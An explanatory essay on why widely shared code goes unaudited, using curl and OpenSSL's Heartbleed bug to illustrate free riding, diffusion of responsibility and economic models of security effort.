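# Why widely shared code and AI components go unexamined: free riding, diffusion of responsibility and the assumption that someone has checked

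## Shared infrastructure, audits and public goods

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet. Its developers also publish it as a library, libcurl: a body of code that other programmers build into their own products instead of writing the same functions themselves. Modern cars contain it. Stenberg (2025), in *car brands running curl*, listed 47 brands whose documentation or dashboard screens show curl's name or copyright notice, and he estimated the number of vehicles at several hundred million. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer, and even he can only guess what the cars do with it (fetch maps, music and software updates, presumably), because the manufacturers do not tell him. They did not write libcurl, and many of them buy their software ready-made from a small number of suppliers.

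Phones, televisions, game consoles and servers also contain curl. The project estimates more than twenty billion installations, but Everything curl's *Users of curl* explains that this is guesswork, because anyone may copy the code without reporting it. The code is 176,000 lines long, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), and 1,465 people have contributed to it.

curl is a piece of shared infrastructure, meaning a component, dataset or model that many independent organisations build on and that few of them produced. In software most such components are open source: their authors publish the code for anyone to read, use and change. Sharma (2023), in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons*, cites an industry study of 2,409 codebases that found open-source code in 97 percent of them.

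Sharing code saves a lot of work, but it also puts any flaw in the code into every product that includes it, and it doesn't settle who should look for the flaw. Sometimes nobody looks thoroughly. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read private data from web servers' memory, was in the OpenSSL encryption library for two years before anyone reported it. Economics and social psychology offer several explanations for this lack of scrutiny, and the same explanations may apply to the datasets, benchmarks and models that AI developers now share. Judging these explanations requires knowing what counts as examining code and who benefits when someone does it.

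### Using, testing, reviewing and auditing

When people say that thousands of others have looked at a program, they may have any of four activities in mind.

Users find faults by running into them, and they never run into many of them. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the curl project 45 reports of possible security vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) remarks that most of these were problems "no user ever ran into", and he takes that as a reason to worry less about them. But flaws that users don't run into can still be serious. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in years. It arises only when a malicious server pauses an upload, sends back part of a reply and then cuts the transfer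 off, so people who upload files to honest servers would not encounter it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, but it would let the server run its own code on the victim's machine.

Functional testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what its designers intended. According to Stenberg, curl has thousands of such test cases. They cover the situations that somebody thought of, but security flaws tend to occur in situations that nobody did. Fuzzing reaches some of these by automatically feeding a program vast numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. curl's developers have done this for years.

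On curl, both people and AI tools review proposed changes before they go into the code, and Stenberg admits that bugs still get through. Reviewers look mainly at what is new. John Viega, who wrote the mailing-list manager Mailman, made a related point about casual readers in Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* (2000). They usually open the source to change something, so they read the part they want to change, and a programmer busy adding a feature is seldom thinking about security.

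An audit is a deliberate, skilled search for flaws in an existing artefact. The auditor tries to find out how the program could fail, rather than adding a feature or using it to finish a task. An audit can cover one module or the whole artefact. A scan by an AI model counts as an audit if someone directs it to look for flaws and checks the results. Such a search can add a lot to the other three activities. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI-driven scans of curl led to between two and three hundred bug fixes, in code that had already been through years of use, testing and review, as well as several paid audits.

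The same figure is also a reason for caution about audits, since the earlier ones had left those bugs in place. Viega describes a worse case, the file-transfer server wu-ftpd. It had fewer than 8,000 lines of code, and both hackers and security auditors had examined it many times, yet several subtle flaws survived for years. Researchers who ran a detection tool on it got a warning about one of the flaws, studied the code for a couple of days, and wrongly concluded that no attacker could exploit it. Whether anyone has audited a program is therefore a separate question from whether it has undiscovered flaws.

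### What kind of good an audit is

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else, and non-excludable if its provider cannot keep others from using it. A public good has both properties. National defence is the standard example, while a grain of rice has neither property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the modern form of non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and that of non-excludability to Richard Musgrave a few years later.

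The published result of an audit is a public good. Suppose an auditor discovers that libcurl mishandles a certain kind of web address, and the maintainers publish the finding with a corrected version. BMW can install the correction without using it up, and Toyota can install it too, whether or not it paid anything, because curl's licence lets everyone have the code. The auditor's time is a private good, because a week spent on libcurl is a week that no other library gets, and an auditor can refuse to work for someone who does not pay. Whoever commissions an audit and publishes it is therefore buying a private good and using it to provide a public one.

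Donors paid a security firm to audit TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, and anybody who used the program stood to gain from the findings. The cryptographer Matthew Green and the scientist Kenneth White organised the audit. In *An update on Truecrypt*, Green (2013) reported that 1,434 donors from over 90 countries had given $62,104 and 32.6 bitcoin. The organisers used the money to hire the firm, iSEC Partners, to examine large parts of the Windows version.

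An audit is a public good only if it is published. If a carmaker audited libcurl, repaired its own copy and kept the report private, the report would be what CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* calls a club good. It would be non-rival, because one reader's use would not reduce another's, but excludable, because the carmaker could keep others from reading it. The table compares the various goods.

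| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves no less for others |
|---|---|---|
| **The provider can keep others out** | Private good: a week of an auditor's time | Club good: an audit report for paying members only |
| **The provider cannot keep others out** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: a published audit and the corrected code |

A free rider benefits from a good that others pay for while contributing nothing, or less than the good is worth to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two people and a radio station, and the same reasoning applies to two firms and an audit. Suppose the audit costs 150 and is worth 100 to each firm. The total benefit of 200 exceeds the cost, and if the firms split the bill, each ends up 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each firm therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other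 does: it gets 100 instead of 25 if the other pays, and zero instead of minus 50 if the other does not. As a result, neither pays and the audit does not take place.

"Free riding" in this sense describes an incentive and need not imply bad behaviour. Stenberg complained that none of the companies behind those 47 car brands was sponsoring curl, but he also wrote that they were within their rights. A Mercedes-Benz employee replied under his post that the company had sponsored the project in the past, "although with a very small monthly commitment". A small contribution can still be free riding by the definition above if the code is worth much more than that to the firm.

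### Why the commons is the wrong comparison

Writers on open source often call this a "tragedy of the commons", in which people deplete a resource that is open to all. In a fishery, each boat takes fish that another could have caught, every skipper has reason to take more, and the stock collapses. *Addressing open source's free rider problem*, an essay by the founder of the funding platform Gratipay, draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries and forests and points out that software differs because many people can use it without depleting it.

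Another billion copies of libcurl would not affect the existing ones. Like other public goods, the library suffers from too little provision, not from overuse as a fishery does. Limiting the catch can save a fishery, but limiting downloads of libcurl would deprive people of a useful library and would not in itself pay for any auditing.

Sharma, by contrast, classes open source as an "impure" public good that is "somewhat rivalrous", and argues that people overuse it as well as underfund it, which overloads the community maintaining it. She is right that the community is overloaded. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 because they could not keep up, and in October they made the less serious reports public, partly in the hope that outsiders would help. The strain extends well beyond curl. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities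 to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities.

The scarce resource in these cases, though, is the maintainers' time, not the code. People who file reports or ask for help use up that time. A car that downloads a map does not, and one reader of the Gratipay essay objected for this reason that free riders put no strain on a project at all. That goes too far if, as Sharma argues, companies neglect basic precautions and then leave the community to clean up. Maintainers' attention is the part of open source that can be depleted, like a fishery. An audit's value depends on it too, because a list of flaws protects nobody until someone has time to fix them.

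### Three explanations for a missing audit

The most familiar explanation is free riding. Users would value an audit but do not pay for one, because they will benefit anyway if someone else pays. The 2014 Scientific American essay *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* applied this explanation to OpenSSL and suggested that spending another million dollars or two on an audit might well have prevented the Heartbleed bug.

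Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could act too. On this account, people who could audit shared code do not feel that doing so is their job.

The popularity inference is the assumption that, because many people use a piece of code, someone must have checked it. People who make this inference don't check the code themselves because they believe someone else already has.

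Writers tend to run these together. The Gratipay essay quotes Nadia Eghbal, author of a report on digital infrastructure, who says that nobody has an incentive to contribute to open source, "figuring that somebody else will step in". The missing incentive is free riding; the expectation about somebody else is closer to diffusion of responsibility. Viega's account of Mailman has a different tense. His program had glaring security holes for three years, thousands of people installed it, and no one reported a thing. Everyone, he concluded, had assumed that someone else *had done* the auditing. (He was inferring this from their silence. Users who never gave the matter a thought would have been just as silent.)

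Free riding can leave shared code unaudited even when nobody wrongly assumes that someone has checked it. In an invented example, ten firms use a small library that reads image files, and all of them know it has never been audited. An audit would cost $100,000 and be worth $30,000 to each firm. No firm will spend $100,000 to gain $30,000, and each would like the other nine to share the bill. A common fund or a compulsory levy would solve this problem. Announcing that the library needs an audit would not help, because the firms already know that.

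Now suppose a foundation funds the audit and each firm has a qualified engineer with time to spare. All ten engineers know the library needs an audit, but each can see nine others who could do it equally well, so none of them starts. More money would not help, but assigning the task to a particular person would.

Or suppose a single firm would gladly pay the whole cost of an audit and has one employee whose job is to arrange audits. She sees that the library has millions of downloads, assumes that someone must have examined it already, and doesn't arrange one. A public record of who examined which version, and when, might change her mind, but a fund or a clearer assignment of duties would not.

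Real cases are harder to classify. TrueCrypt had never been audited before Green and White's appeal, according to Help Net Security's *TrueCrypt to go through a crowdfunded, public security audit*, and about two months later they had the money to begin. The appeal told people that nobody had checked, which may have weakened the popularity inference, but it also gave donors a common fund and put two named people in charge. Because it addressed all three obstacles at once, its success cannot show which of them had mattered.

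curl's July pause is just as ambiguous. The maintainers went on supporting paying customers throughout, which gave any anxious company a reason to sign a support contract. None did, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. Companies that were worried, but counted on somebody else's contract to keep the code safe, would have done exactly the same.

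## How OpenSSL was funded and reviewed before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a better-documented case than curl. It had paying customers, the man who handled its money published an account of its finances in April 2014, and the project's public archive shows who wrote and who approved the code that contained the Heartbleed bug.

OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and any site whose address begins with "https". Mail servers, databases and private networks also use it. A few programmers started the project in 1998 with about 165,000 lines of code from an older library, whose two authors had left for jobs in industry. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) put the total at 429,699 lines by the time of the bug.

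### How the bug worked

The Heartbeat extension lets either end of a TLS connection check whether the other is still there. One end sends a short message, and the other returns an exact copy of its contents. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defines the format. A request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes for the length of the contents (the "payload"), the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding.

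Suppose a browser sent the payload "bird" and correctly stated its length as four. A server running OpenSSL 1.0.1 then did the following:

1. It read the stated length, four, and noted where in its memory the payload began.
2. It set aside enough memory for a reply with a four-byte payload.
3. It copied four bytes into the reply, starting at the "b".
4. It added fresh padding and sent the reply.

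An attacker could send the same four letters but state the length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The server would then copy "bird", the padding after it and roughly 65,500 bytes of whatever came next in its memory, and send all of it to the attacker. OpenSSL recorded the incoming message's actual length but never compared it with the stated length.

The neighbouring memory often held nothing of interest, but it could hold another visitor's password or the server's private key, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* warned that attackers could repeat the request as often as they liked and collect another 64 kilobytes each time. When the internet company Cloudflare challenged outsiders to steal the private key from a vulnerable server, two people succeeded.

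Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, fixed Heartbleed with a few lines that make OpenSSL discard any heartbeat message whose stated length is too large for the data that arrived. A comment beside the new check cites section 4 of the specification, which already required receivers to discard such messages silently. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the faulty code, was the specification's first-named author.

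The change that introduced the feature, Henson's *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, contains a length check for the requests that OpenSSL sends. Those always have 18 bytes of payload and 16 of padding, and the code checks that the total, 34, does not exceed 16,381. Seggelmann had evidently thought about lengths, but he failed to check the one supplied by the sender of an incoming request.

### Who had looked at the code

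Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, describes Seggelmann as a graduate student and an unpaid volunteer. Seggelmann gives a slightly different account in *heartbleed developer talks about the error in openssl programm*, published by his later employer, Deutsche Telekom. He says he was working on a university research project in Münster that used OpenSSL, and he passed on the bug fixes and new features that came out of it. OpenSSL therefore paid nothing for the heartbeat code, but Seggelmann was well qualified to write it and had already fixed several of the library's bugs.

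The code went through several rewrites over a few weeks before Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's most active developer, accepted it on 31 December 2011. In his archived note, Henson named Seggelmann as the submitter and wrote "Reviewed by: steve". In *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*, Seggelmann told Grubb that the mistake was "quite trivial" and that the reviewer had apparently overlooked it too.

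Seggelmann and Henson had another chance to notice the missing length check on 27 February 2012, when Henson added a further patch from Seggelmann, *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support* (Henson, 2012). The payload length remained unchecked, and version 1.0.1 came out sixteen days later.

The specification had more readers than that. It went through public review at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and its acknowledgments thank nine people for their comments. OpenSSL (2014) credits Bodo Moeller and one of the nine, Adam Langley, with preparing the repair two years later. The specification stated the rule correctly, but checking that OpenSSL followed it was a separate job, and nothing in the record shows that any of these readers did it.

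The Register concluded that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied the faulty code before other software makers adopted it. The number is uncertain because anyone who read the code without noticing the bug would have left no record.

Most websites didn't need heartbeats, which are mainly useful in DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that can lose data. The specification does give a use for them in ordinary TLS, where they can check that the other end is alive at shorter intervals than the underlying connection would. *frequency and size of heartbeat requests* (Salz, 2017) therefore goes a little far in calling it a bug that OpenSSL enabled them there. But to turn heartbeats off, a website's administrators had to rebuild the library without them, because there was no setting for it.

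### Two discoveries in two weeks

Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found the bug on 21 March 2014, according to *The Matter of Heartbleed* by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. Google repaired its own servers that day and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The Finnish security company Codenomicon found the bug independently, on 2 April according to the same paper. Jussi Eronen of Finland's national cyber security centre, which took Codenomicon's report, corrected the public timeline in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (2014), dating Codenomicon's discovery to about 9:30 a.m. on 3 April, Finnish time. It was still 2 April in California then, so the two dates may well agree. The Finnish centre contacted OpenSSL on 7 April, and OpenSSL announced the bug and released the repair the same day.

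Codenomicon's engineers came across the bug while developing new features for their testing tools. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal it, because software working normally states the length correctly and gets a correct reply. By then the flaw had been in released versions for just over two years. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of the popular sites using https were vulnerable at the time of disclosure, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites. They searched stored traffic from four networks and found no attacks from before the announcement, but attempts began within a day after it.

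The same researchers think it likely that "a code review would have uncovered the vulnerability". Henson had reviewed the code, so they must mean a more thorough review, or one by someone else. They make the remark in passing, and none of their measurements test it.

### What the foundation earned

Steve Marquess, a former consultant to the US Department of Defense, set up the OpenSSL Software Foundation in 2009 to raise money for the library's developers. He published an essay on the foundation's finances within days of Heartbleed's disclosure. The foundation had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, a figure that became famous.

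Besides receiving donations, the foundation sold support contracts and its developers' time, though many people took the $2,000 in donations for the whole budget. Marquess wrote that its gross revenue had never exceeded $1 million in a year. In NPR's *Who Should Pay To Keep The Internet's Locks Secure?*, he said that corporate contracts brought in "quite a bit" but paid for work specific to each company, and that only $2,000 came in for upkeep in 2013. *Quality Software Costs Money*, by Kamp, a long-standing FreeBSD developer who has lived on community funding himself, counted only the donations. He reckoned that $2,000 bought about 20 hours of a good programmer's attention a year, for more than half a million lines of code by his count, and he thought this explained the code's condition.

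Marquess published only a ceiling, "under $1 million". At the foundation's rate of $250 an hour, a full $1 million would correspond to 4,000 hours, or roughly two people working full time for a year, before any expenses. Outside testing for government approval cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and a single server upgrade in Germany cost $8,200, more than four years' donations. OpenSSL was poor even by the corrected figure, but some organisations were paying it far more than $2,000, and none of them was paying for a thorough examination of the code.

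### What the customers bought

Millman reports in *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* that OpenSSL support contracts started at $20,000 a year. Marquess told LinuxInsider that donations went at the end of each year to the team member who had done the most thankless work.

| Source of income | What the payer received | What other users gained |
|---|---|---|
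| Donations | Nothing specific | A small reward for unpaid upkeep |
| Support contracts | Help with problems, sooner than others got it | The resulting fixes, most of which the team would have made anyway |
| New features | A newer version of TLS, for example, or faster running on certain hardware | The same feature |
| FIPS 140-2 validation | A version certified to a US government standard | Little, unless they needed the certificate |
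| Specialised consulting | OpenSSL adapted to the customer's own system | Usually nothing |

With very few exceptions (Marquess names Qualys and PSW Group), the contracts were for specific deliverables. They did not pay for managing releases, reviewing code or refactoring it (tidying its structure without changing what it does). Marquess told LinuxInsider that formal audits would be great but "would require funding we don't have". NPR reported that OpenSSL had never had a complete security audit.

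Commercial work also tended to increase the amount of code an auditor would have to read. Over fifteen years the library grew by an average of 1,575 lines a month. After Heartbleed, a group of programmers started their own version, LibreSSL, and deleted about 90,000 lines in a week without affecting how it ran. Customers did not pay for all of that growth. The heartbeat feature, which contained the bug, came out of university research, but the contracts took up the time of the few people who might have caught it.

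FIPS validation took up a good deal of that time. FIPS 140-2 is a US government security standard for encryption products, and a joint American and Canadian programme decides whether a product meets it. Agencies of the Department of Defense had helped fund OpenSSL's validations for over a decade, so OpenSSL did have a rich user that paid substantial sums. Marquess thought this money did nothing for the library's overall quality. The developers had to change working code to meet peculiar requirements, which arguably made it worse.

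OpenSSL's first validation project began in 2003, and its official funding ran out after six months. On a Thursday in June 2006, the validation programme demanded a long list of further changes by Monday morning. If the team missed the deadline, it would have to start again, which Marquess expected to take another three years. Henson, who was on holiday with a laptop and a slow connection, worked through the night and sent a preliminary solution. Marquess remembered it as days of pointless work.

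That is one man's opinion, and he wrote the essay to ask for a different kind of funding. However, validation was one of the services his foundation sold, so he had a commercial reason to speak well of it. Kamp exaggerates when he calls the foundation a FIPS consultancy that did little else, but his description supports the same view.

### Contracts that nobody had time for

More money would not have helped immediately. In April 2014 the foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was working on, because none of the qualified developers was free. At $250 an hour, that is 400 hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. Some clients asked whether a higher fee would help, and Marquess told them it wouldn't. One had asked to be told if the developer Andy Polyakov ever had spare time.

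Henson was the only team member without another full-time job. The others put their day jobs, their families and OpenSSL's own upkeep ahead of contract work, even at $250 an hour. Few people could have joined them, because the work requires good programmers who are also cryptographers, and such people usually have well-paid jobs already. Some who did help could only advise, because their employment contracts barred them from writing code for the project.

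Much of the work therefore fell to Henson. He made about 60 percent of all changes to the code, twice as many as Polyakov, the next most active developer, and he wrote or approved most of what the project had added in recent years. Reviewing Seggelmann's patch was one of his many jobs. He also lived on contract work, and unpaid review took up hours he could have billed to clients. Marquess said that Henson could have earned a lot more if he had been willing to neglect OpenSSL.

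Marquess reported having more paid work than he could staff, and in the same essay he asked for more money. These are consistent because a few weeks of contract work, even at a good rate, will not persuade anyone to leave a secure job, but a salary might. Marquess wanted at least half a dozen people working on OpenSSL full time without having to look for commercial work, and he later said that a few million dollars a year would be enough.

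The shortage of developers did not rule out an audit either. TrueCrypt's donors had just hired an outside firm to audit that program, and such a firm could have audited OpenSSL without waiting for Henson to be free. He and his colleagues would still have had to deal with the findings, though dealing with Heartbleed would have been quick.

### The response, and the people who missed the bug

In the week after the disclosure, about two hundred people donated to the foundation. Most gave $5 or $10, and the total was about $9,000, more than four times what it usually received in donations in a year. At the foundation's rate, that pays for 36 hours of work. Marquess was touched, but he didn't think it was realistic or right to expect individuals to support the library. He wanted governments and the large companies that built OpenSSL into products they sold to fund it.

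Some companies did contribute. LinuxInsider found that the foundation named four sponsors on its website and said others preferred to remain anonymous. Cisco told NPR that it gave no money but that its employees helped with the code. But the computer scientist Ed Felten called the websites relying on OpenSSL free riders. David Chartier, the chief executive of Codenomicon, disagreed that free riding was the lesson, saying that all software has bugs no matter who pays for it.

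Marquess himself supplied some of the best evidence for Chartier's side. In a footnote to the essay, he asked why the bug had taken so long to find and listed the people who could have found it. The programmer who wrote the code knew the specification as well as anyone, and the OpenSSL team had reviewed his work. The whole OpenSSL community could see the code, and multinational companies and government agencies with huge resources used it. Academic researchers had studied OpenSSL closely for years and published many papers on it, and finding the bug would have earned any of them a reputation. Even Google, with all its talent, took two years to find it. Marquess thought it unsurprising that a few overworked volunteers had missed one bug, and wondered why it hadn't happened more often.

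The list shows that a shortage of money at OpenSSL can't be the whole explanation, since many of these people had plenty of money or needed none. It is weaker as evidence that the bug was hard to see, because Marquess doesn't show that most of the people who could have read the heartbeat code did so. Researchers who studied OpenSSL closely may have spent their time on other parts of it, and Durumeric and colleagues remark that few people had paid any attention to the Heartbeat extension before April 2014. Apart from the two finders, only Seggelmann and Henson are known to have examined this code with care. An intelligence agency may also have found the bug and kept quiet about it. Marquess allowed for that and added that, for OpenSSL's users, it was no better than nobody finding the bug.

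## Why users of shared code do not pay to have it audited

Marquess's list of those who could have found Heartbleed included multinational companies that could easily have afforded an audit of OpenSSL. The economic model of free riding explains how each company could act sensibly and yet none would pay for the audit. But the model implies that a large enough user should pay for it alone, which is harder to reconcile with OpenSSL's history.

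### What an audit is worth and what one user will pay

Paul Samuelson's condition, from 1954, describes the right amount of a public good: keep providing it until the benefit of one more unit, summed over everyone who uses it, has fallen to the cost of that unit. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, credits Howard Bowen and Erik Lindahl with the same insight some years earlier. The summing is what sets public goods apart. If firms hire auditors for private work, total demand is the number of hours that each firm would buy at the going price, added together. A published audit gives every firm the benefit of the same hours, so one adds up what the next hour is worth to each firm. If that hour is worth b₁ to the first firm, b₂ to the second and so on, and costs c, the condition is

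b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c.

A firm that considers only its own interests stops much sooner, when its own b has fallen to c.

Suppose 1,000 firms use a library, and a $500,000 audit would save each of them $5,000 in expected losses (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability). The audit would save them $5 million in total, ten times its cost, but no firm buys it because the buyer would spend $500,000 to save itself only $5,000.

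Sharing the bill would cost each firm $500 and leave it $4,500 better off. But when 999 firms have paid and the last is deciding, its $500 would buy only a thousandth of the auditors' time. If savings are proportional to that time, the payment would save all the users $5,000 in total, but the firm itself would get only $5 of that. It therefore keeps its $500, and every other firm can do the same calculation.

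A firm has good reason to contribute if the audit goes ahead only when all 1,000 firms pay, because refusing would then cost the firm its $5,000. But such an agreement is hard to arrange, and an organiser who had collected 999 payments would be tempted to proceed anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume on this difficulty. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

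A smaller group of users might agree to pay for an audit. Friedman's *The Value of A Privileged Minority* describes a contract among a few beneficiaries who together gain more than the whole cost and are few enough to reach agreement. In the example, any 101 firms would gain by splitting the bill, but only about $50 each, which would hardly cover their legal fees. Ten firms with $60,000 each at stake could pay $50,000 each and would be much more likely to agree.

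*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) proves that no system of taxes and rewards can always bring about the best level of security spending while also attracting every user voluntarily and needing no outside money. A user who stays out still benefits from the security that the others pay for, so the organiser cannot threaten to withhold it. Some funds for shared security will therefore need either compulsion or a subsidy.

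### A firm large enough to pay alone

If a firm with $2 million at stake also uses the library, it gains $1.5 million after paying for the audit. It therefore buys the audit on its own, and the 1,000 smaller firms get their $5 million of benefits without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" in his 1965 book on collective action.

Even a privileged group tends to get too little auditing. Suppose a second audit, also costing $500,000, would save each firm a fifth as much as the first. Together the firms would save $1.4 million, so by Samuelson's condition the audit is worth buying. But the large firm would save only $400,000, which is less than the price, so it stops after the first.

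*Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2008) describes an experiment in an Amsterdam laboratory in which 81 participants played in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, every player received twenty tokens and could keep them or put them into a common pot. In ordinary groups, each token in the pot paid every player half a token, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. In privileged groups, one player instead received one and a half tokens for each token in the pot, and therefore did best by contributing everything.

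The privileged groups contributed more than the ordinary ones, but still much less than the amount that would have maximized the group's earnings. In some sessions, players could also pay one token to deduct three from another player. This removed the privileged groups' advantage entirely, because the players with less to gain responded only weakly to punishment. Reuben and Riedl had suggested beforehand that such players might see the large contributor as merely selfish and feel no duty to reciprocate. If smaller software firms react in the same way, a company that audits shared code cannot expect its example to persuade others to contribute much money.

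A second firm with $2 million at stake would make the audit less certain. Each large firm would gain $1.5 million by paying, but $2 million if the other paid. Mozsar points out that when several members can each afford a public good, they can free ride on one another, and the group may end up without it. (Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.)

### Three ways for efforts to combine

How much each user contributes also depends on how separate efforts add up. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, has two users choose amounts of effort, x₁ and x₂. The system works with probability P(F), where F is their combined effort, and each extra unit of F raises P by less than the one before. User i receives a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so the user's expected payoff is

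P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ.

Varian then looks for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices that neither user could improve on by changing only their own.

Suppose, for example, that F weeks of auditing give the library a probability P(F) = F/(1 + F) of being safe, which is one-half after one week, two-thirds after two and three-quarters after three. Each week costs 1, and a safe library is worth 9 to firm A and 16 to firm B.

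Under *total effort*, F is the sum x₁ + x₂. Each firm wants auditing to continue until the value it gets from a little more, vᵢ·P′(F), equals cᵢ. A therefore wants two weeks in total and B wants three. B will top up whatever A buys until the total reaches three, so A gains nothing by paying for any of it, and B buys all three weeks. Varian showed that, in general, the user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies everything and everyone else free rides. The firms' combined value of 25 would justify four weeks.

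The result is this extreme because Varian assumes that a user's willingness to pay does not depend on how rich the user is. Bergstrom considers this assumption unrealistic for communities choosing public services, since it implies that rich and poor communities would choose the same ones. The assumption is more plausible for a company comparing the price of an audit with its expected losses.

With *best shot*, F is the larger of the two efforts. Varian treats this as equivalent to total effort, with the keenest user again doing everything. But the example has a second equilibrium, in which A buys a two-week audit and B does nothing, so the library gets the less thorough audit. B cannot add to A's audit and would have to pay for a separate three-week one. That would cost 3 and raise the chance of safety from two-thirds to three-quarters, which is worth only 1.33 to B.

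In the *weakest link* case, F is the smaller of the two efforts. Neither firm gains by doing more than the other, and A will not do more than two weeks. Any effort from zero to two weeks is therefore an equilibrium if both firms match it.

| Technology | Combined effort F | Who supplies it in equilibrium | Firms A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | The user with the highest benefit-cost ratio | B buys three weeks, A none |
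| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂) | A single user, not always the keenest | B buys three weeks, or A buys two |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂) | Both equally, up to the level that the least keen user wants | Two weeks each at most |

The firm with the most at stake can sometimes do better by committing first to buy nothing. Under total effort, if B does this, A buys two weeks of auditing and B's payoff is 10.7, compared with 9 if B had bought three weeks itself. Varian shows that when users under total effort choose in turn, and the second sees what the first chose, the system is never more reliable than when they choose simultaneously, and it can be less reliable.

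In this model, having more users does little to increase auditing. If every user is like A, they buy two weeks of auditing in total, whether there is one user or ten thousand, but the best amount rises from two weeks for one user to 29 weeks for a hundred. When users differ, a newcomer helps only if they want auditing more, or can do it more cheaply, than any existing user. In the weakest-link case, a newcomer can do harm by being more careless than every existing user.

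### Which tasks in auditing fit which technology

Finding a particular flaw is mostly a best-shot problem, in which the result depends on the best single effort. Once Mehta had found Heartbleed, the repair did not need Codenomicon's discovery twelve days later, and ten people who glance at a function are less useful than one who works through it. But the model fits imperfectly, because nobody knows beforehand which search will succeed, so a second search can still help. If two auditors work independently and each has an even chance of noticing a flaw, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them will.

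How well a large codebase such as OpenSSL is audited depends largely on total effort, because several people can cover more of the code than one if they divide it up and don't all begin with the same well-known functions. Anderson (2020), in the security textbook chapter *Economics*, also says that testing for vulnerabilities may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Writing correct code can instead depend on the weakest link, because the most careless programmer may introduce the flaw. He infers that a growing software company should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers, and he reports that Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers by the early 2000s.

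Some shared defences are also only as strong as their weakest link. If several servers use the same private key, an attacker can steal it from any server that nobody has repaired. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives the example of a company network that an intruder enters through one weak password. An audit alone cannot protect systems that their owners neglect. In 2021 a researcher disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j. Sharma cites a finding that 30 percent of organisations had not begun to look for it in their systems, despite the warnings.

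### Why the largest users had not found Heartbleed earlier

The model therefore predicts that a user with a lot to lose and cheap access to experts will look for flaws. Google fits this description well, and Mehta was auditing OpenSSL when he found the bug. He gave his first interview about it to the podcast Risky Business (*Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*). In a news article reposted by the blog kogonuso (2014), he describes "laborious auditing" of the SSL code, line by line. Schneier was therefore too sweeping when he wrote that none of the thousands of large companies using OpenSSL had taken the time to review it after release, since Google did, though only after two years.

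Varian's model is roughly right about who would find the flaw, but it explains little about the delay, because its users choose their effort only once and it doesn't include time. Several factors it leaves out might explain why a large user with much at stake did not look sooner.

Large users can repair their own copies without telling anyone. Google did this with the Heartbleed bug for the eleven days before it told OpenSSL, which a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2014) called "completely understandable". Some other companies also learned of the bug before the public did. Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* lists Facebook, Cloudflare and the content delivery company Akamai among them, and Amazon Web Services, Twitter, Yahoo and Cisco among those without early notice. Private repairs can therefore explain some days of silence, but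 not the two years the bug went unreported, at least in Google's case, because its own servers still needed fixing in March 2014.

Somebody may also have found the flaw and kept it secret, as Marquess acknowledged. Anderson writes that intelligence agencies or criminals often secretly use a vulnerability before an honest researcher rediscovers it. Firms such as Zerodium buy flaws to sell to governments, and he puts the price of some iPhone flaws at a million dollars or more.

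A more general explanation is that much of the damage falls on other people. In Varian's formula, v is the user's own potential loss, which may be a fraction of the total harm. If four-fifths of the $2 million in potential losses in the earlier example would fall on the firm's customers, through stolen passwords and fraud, the firm's own stake is only $400,000. It therefore no longer buys the $500,000 audit, although the audit would prevent as much harm as before.

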